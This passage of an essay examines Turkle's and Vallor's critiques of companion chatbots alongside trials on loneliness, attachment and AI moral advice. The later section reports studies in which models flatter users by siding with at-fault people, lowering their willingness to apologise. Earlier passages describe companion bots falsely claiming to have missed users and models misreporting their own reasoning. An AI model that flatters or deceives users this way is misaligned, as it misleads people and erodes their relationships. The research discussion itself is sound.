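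The participants who benefited most were the ones the researchers had misled. This is awkward for companies, because a chatbot that passed for a person would presumably comfort people more, but would do so through the deception that Turkle objects to.

### Trials over several weeks

Testing the claims about lost practice requires studies that follow people over time. One of the largest is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, which used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants reported their loneliness, how much they socialised with people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use.

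The assigned conditions had modest, mixed effects. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones. The clearest pattern was that, in every condition, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end, and to socialise less.

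Turkle would predict that pattern, but the researchers set only a short daily minimum for chatting and let participants decide how much more to chat. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or both. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use did more harm than four weeks without one.

Results are better for chatbots in shorter studies. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching videos did. This largely confirms the claim that the performance comforts people.

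Newer trials suggest that the comfort may do people little good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a model was in trials with 3,532 participants. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health, although they came to see the relationship-seeking versions as more like a friend and less like a tool.

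That shift is the closest result in these trials to Turkle's prediction that people will accept the performance. None of the trials tested her claim about skill. Hours spent with other people are a rough proxy for practice, but a person can see friends less often without getting worse at listening to them. A direct test would have to assign people to spend months with or without a companion chatbot, then observe how they handle an argument with a friend or a friend's bad news.

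## Vallor: the reflection of care and the loss of moral skill

Shannon Vallor shares Turkle's worry that people who rely on machines will get out of practice at relating to each other, but she is mainly concerned with moral practice. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that a chatbot takes no part in moral thinking, however good its answers sound, and that people who leave care and judgement to machines will get worse at both.

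### What the mirror reflects

In her *Inaugural Lecture* at the University of Edinburgh, Vallor compared a language model to a glass mirror. The polished glass is the learning algorithm and the mathematical model it produces. The light is data, first the mass of human writing in the training set and later the user's prompt, and the reflected image is the reply.

Vallor said that "a reflection of a mind is not a mind". On her account, a chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry" reflects all the people who have written those words to someone bereaved, but without their sorrow, just as the face in a bathroom mirror has no warmth or depth.

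The comparison assumes part of what it is supposed to show. An image of a flame isn't hot, so if thinking is like burning, a reflection of it isn't thinking. But a copy of a sum is still a sum, so if thinking is like adding, a good enough reflection might also think. Vallor takes the first view because she considers thinking a kind of experience. She told Nautilus in 2024, "Thinking without experience is like water without the hydrogen."

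She also argues that AI mirrors point to the past, because their predictions can only extend patterns in existing data. Developers can turn up the randomness in a model's output, but in her view this only produces a wilder guess from the same data. When she prompted language models for art styles that nobody had invented yet, they returned bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art, which artists had been making for years. People who use such mirrors to decide what to do next are putting "straitjackets on our moral, intellectual, cultural and political imagination", she writes in a passage quoted in Technology and Society's *Book Review*. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this her most original claim.

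Relying on past writing is hardly a fault in condolences, since words of sympathy are meant to be familiar. It matters more where moral attitudes have changed. A model trained only on letters from 1950 would probably have little to offer a man grieving for his male partner, because few people then wrote to console such men.

### The chatbot that says it missed you

Vallor discusses companion chatbots, such as Replika or Xiaoice, that tell a returning user they have been missing them all day. She regards this claim as untrue and adds that the chatbot has no concept of emotional truth to betray. It has no body that could ache and cannot feel time drag. The University of Helsinki's *Writing exercise about AI companionship* includes this passage among several from her book and invites people with AI companions to say what she gets wrong.

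A chatbot's claim that it missed a user is an easier case for Vallor than "I'm so sorry". Even someone who suspects that language models have feelings should doubt that one spent the day missing a particular user, because the model doesn't process that user's conversation between messages.

Turkle complains mostly about what people receive from machines, whereas Vallor also objects that users have nobody to look after. She thinks the richest part of love is discovering that you are as committed to another person's possibilities as to your own. A chatbot has no possibilities of its own for the user to support. It also returns every kindness and never leaves over an insult, and a user who wants it to be cold or hard to get can adjust the settings. Monti et al. (2026) make a similar criticism of Replika in *Missing the human in AI*. They argue that such technology risks dehumanising people by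 inviting emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible".

Vallor doesn't object to a chatbot as light entertainment or temporary relief. She notes that some users have escaped abusive partners and want something safer, and that others are working up to conversations with people. She reserves the word "calamity" for treating a chatbot as a replacement for human love or an improvement on it. Her argument therefore has little force against a chatbot that keeps a lonely person with dementia company. The bereaved user probably isn't looking for love either, and much less than love could console them.

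### Taking part in moral reasons

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the phrase "the space of reasons" for the activity of justifying what we believe and say, and John McDowell extended the idea to morality. Vallor describes being in this space as having the opportunity "to hear, identify, offer, and evaluate reasons", usually with others (quoted in Graeff, 2025, *The AI Mirror book review*). The space of moral reasons includes private struggles with a dilemma and public argument about what is right.

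Suppose the bereaved user's sister accuses the user of staying away from their father's deathbed out of cowardice, and the user says they couldn't leave a sick child. To settle this, each has to hear the other's reasons and perhaps give up some of their own. Vallor thinks a language model produces a verdict without doing any of this. In her lecture she compared it to a robot catapulted to the top of a mountain. The robot hasn't climbed, and if you ask for its route it will make one up.

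Vallor's argument that taking part requires experience draws partly on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that meeting another person's gaze already makes a demand on us. *AI & relationships*, a blog post about the book, quotes her describing this feeling as "a kind of moral weight in their presence". A system without experience cannot feel that weight. In her May 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor calls AI tools "dark inside" and denies that they have empathy or moral intelligence.

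Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor excludes AI because it is opaque, so nobody can discuss with a model how its program reached an answer. He replies that Sellars only required speakers to be able to justify what they say, which language models seem well equipped to do. He adds that ELIZA already made people feel heard and understood, and asks what more anyone could want.

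ELIZA doesn't help his case, because the program made people feel heard by repeating their own sentences back to them. His point about justification is better. A current chatbot can argue that the user did nothing wrong, consider the sister's objection and revise its verdict. To maintain that this isn't taking part, Vallor has to say that the reasons must also matter to whoever exchanges them.

### Does moral competence need shared feeling?

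Paul Bloom, one of the defenders of empathic AI, argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling other people's pain makes us worse at morality. Like a spotlight, affective empathy picks out people who are close to us or resemble us, and we feel it more for one named child than for thousands of unnamed ones. Bloom prefers "rational compassion", which means caring about people and reasoning about how to help them, without necessarily sharing their feelings.

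In her 2002 paper "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency", the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared autistic people with psychopaths, since psychologists described both groups as lacking empathy. Many autistic people are nevertheless very conscientious, and some use explicit reasoning to work out needs that most people sense in others. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act on reasons, and that psychopaths lack this concern. Many autistic people would object to part of her description, because they do feel for others and have trouble mainly with reading them.

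Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, describes the opposing tradition, in which emotion gives people the motive to help. The primatologist Frans de Waal wrote that without emotion we would be like Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*, forever wondering why others feel what they say they feel.

Bloom and Kennett give good reasons to doubt that moral competence requires shared feeling. But the people in their examples still care about something. Bloom's compassionate person wants the sufferer to be better off. Kennett's conscientious agents want to do what is right, which usually includes not hurting anyone. Neither example shows that a system could be morally competent if nothing mattered to it.

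If concern is a stable tendency to give weight to people's interests and to change course when something threatens those interests, a model could have some of it, and researchers could look for it in the model's behaviour. If concern has to be felt, as Vallor's view implies, good behaviour alone would not be enough. Vallor asserts the link between thinking and experience more than she argues for it, and Kennett's emphasis on reasons makes the link less obvious.

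### A chatbot against an ethicist

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times' column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, Scientific American reported. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

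This is an impressive result, but it measures what readers think of the advice. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would not be competent at mathematics, because it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Likewise, advice that matches what most readers already believe could seem correct to them when it isn't.

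Style may matter too. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults blindly rate moral evaluations from GPT-4 and from people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply by other researchers, attributed the model's apparent superiority to its writing style. The original study's human evaluations came from undergraduates, so the reply doesn't directly explain how GPT-4o beat a professional columnist.

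High ratings wouldn't prove that Appiah understands ethics either. Readers credit him with understanding because he has defended his views against objections for decades. A more telling test of a chatbot would be to change one morally important detail, such as whether the dying father had asked his child to stay away, and see whether the advice changes for the right reason.

### What later results have overtaken

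Some of Vallor's 2024 claims about AI reasoning are out of date. In her lecture she said that AI tools "can't actually think their way out of a paper bag" unless the training data contained a bag of that shape. Physics World's *Lost in the mirror* reports a similar claim from her book, that AI cannot truly innovate or solve new challenges. She also told Nautilus that a model's explanation of its own reasoning fails under questioning. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, contradicts the claim about novelty and shows that a model's reasoning can hold up when every line is checked.

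The proof also weakens her argument about the past. If a model trained on old texts can produce new mathematics, its training doesn't obviously confine it to old ethics. Vallor could answer that a proof checker can be used to check whether a model's new idea works, and that no such checker exists for new moral claims. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a difference in feedback that isn't part of the mirror metaphor.

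Her suspicion of models' explanations has held up better. A model can solve a problem correctly and still misreport how it did so, as people often do. Her statement to Nautilus that "we're nowhere near" artificial general intelligence is harder to assess, because she means a machine that can do everything a human mind can. A proof doesn't settle whether AI is near that standard, but the remark was a poor guide to what AI would soon be able to do.

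Bernstein (2025) goes further in *The AI Mirror*, a short review on his website. In 2024 he thought much as Vallor did, but by December 2025 he believed that only an appeal to something like a soul could support her position. He gives the example of a conversation in which Claude suggested crème fraîche and fresh pappardelle for a modern stroganoff. The suggestions seem sensible, although Bernstein notes that Claude has never had dinner. Vallor can accept that a system without experience gives good cooking advice, provided she stops using bad answers as evidence that it cannot think.

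### How people could lose moral skill

Vallor's separate argument about users comes from virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that studies traits such as courage, honesty and compassion. Nobody is born with these traits. As Vallor explained on the podcast The Good Robot, people build them by practising, at first by copying others and later by using their own judgement. If a machine takes over the practice, people may never develop the traits, or may lose them.

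She first applied this idea to robots. In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor (2011) pointed out that philosophers writing about robot carers had neglected what caring does for the carer. A daughter who looks after her father may gain something morally valuable that she couldn't get any other way, and a robot that does everything for him would take this away from her. But Vallor also discussed cases in which robots could help carers keep going or care better. On The Good Robot she recalled that engineers in the early 2000s had imagined machines that would spare carers the physical strain of lifting patients in bed. Those machines still haven't arrived, but chatbots have begun to do some of the listening that carers do.

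In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) took the word "deskilling" from the sociology of work. Factory automation reduced the value of machinists' skills but also created new skilled jobs. She argued that automated weapons, new media and social robots could have a similarly mixed effect on moral skills. Technology could help people become morally better, but she thought market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way.

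Simulated empathy could also cause people other than the user to lose moral skill. If a colleague asks a chatbot to write the condolence letter to the bereaved user, the letter may well be better than one the colleague would have written. But the colleague hasn't had to think about what the father meant to the user, or risk saying the wrong thing. And if the user takes their grief to a chatbot every night, their friends get no practice at listening to it.

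*AI & relationships* points out that how much this matters depends on how often people leave such tasks to AI and what other practice they get. Someone who sends one generated letter and then sits with the family all weekend is in no danger of losing the skill.

### Flattery and unfinished quarrels

In her lecture, Vallor listed how to repair a damaged friendship among the questions that chatbots now answer in milliseconds with unflagging confidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what such answers do to people. They first measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, in 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all cases in which the community had said yes. The models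 sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a single AI reply. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The AI took some participants' side and told others they were wrong. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, try to make things better or change something about themselves.

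| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, with flattery | Willingness to repair, with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This is probably the closest the experiments come to Vallor's fear that machines will shrink the space of moral reasons. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

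The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In the live experiment in their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 10% is therefore the difference between a chatbot that sides with the user and one that sides against them. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiment also used ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

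Warm, friendly wording made no significant difference to either measure. The harm came from taking the user's side, and a chatbot could presumably be kind to someone while telling them that they owe their sister an apology. Whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI also made no significant difference. A flattering friend would probably do similar damage, so the result supports Vallor's worry about users but not her claim about what chatbots lack.

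Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, and many called them objective or fair. This is another reason not to treat ratings as a test of moral understanding, although the people who compared GPT-4o with Appiah were judging advice given to strangers.

Each participant encountered the AI only once and answered questions straight afterwards. Deskilling is a change in what people can do after months or years, including when no chatbot is available. Someone who has just decided not to apologise may still know how to.

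In *Review of The AI Mirror*, Story (2024) is more optimistic than Vallor about the long run. He expects people to outgrow their confusion about chatbots, as they did with photography. Arthur Conan Doyle believed that faked photographs of fairies were real, but people have since learned what a photograph can prove. The labelling experiment suggests that such learning may not be enough. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it still influenced them about as much.

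Story also wishes that Vallor had said more about AI as a way for people to examine themselves, as they do with memoirs. Lee complains that Vallor's recommendations sometimes lack concrete designs. In her lecture, Vallor does begin to describe one, a model tuned to ask new questions instead of answering the user's. Such a chatbot might ask the bereaved user what their sister had to cope with alone that week, and leave the user to decide whether to call her.
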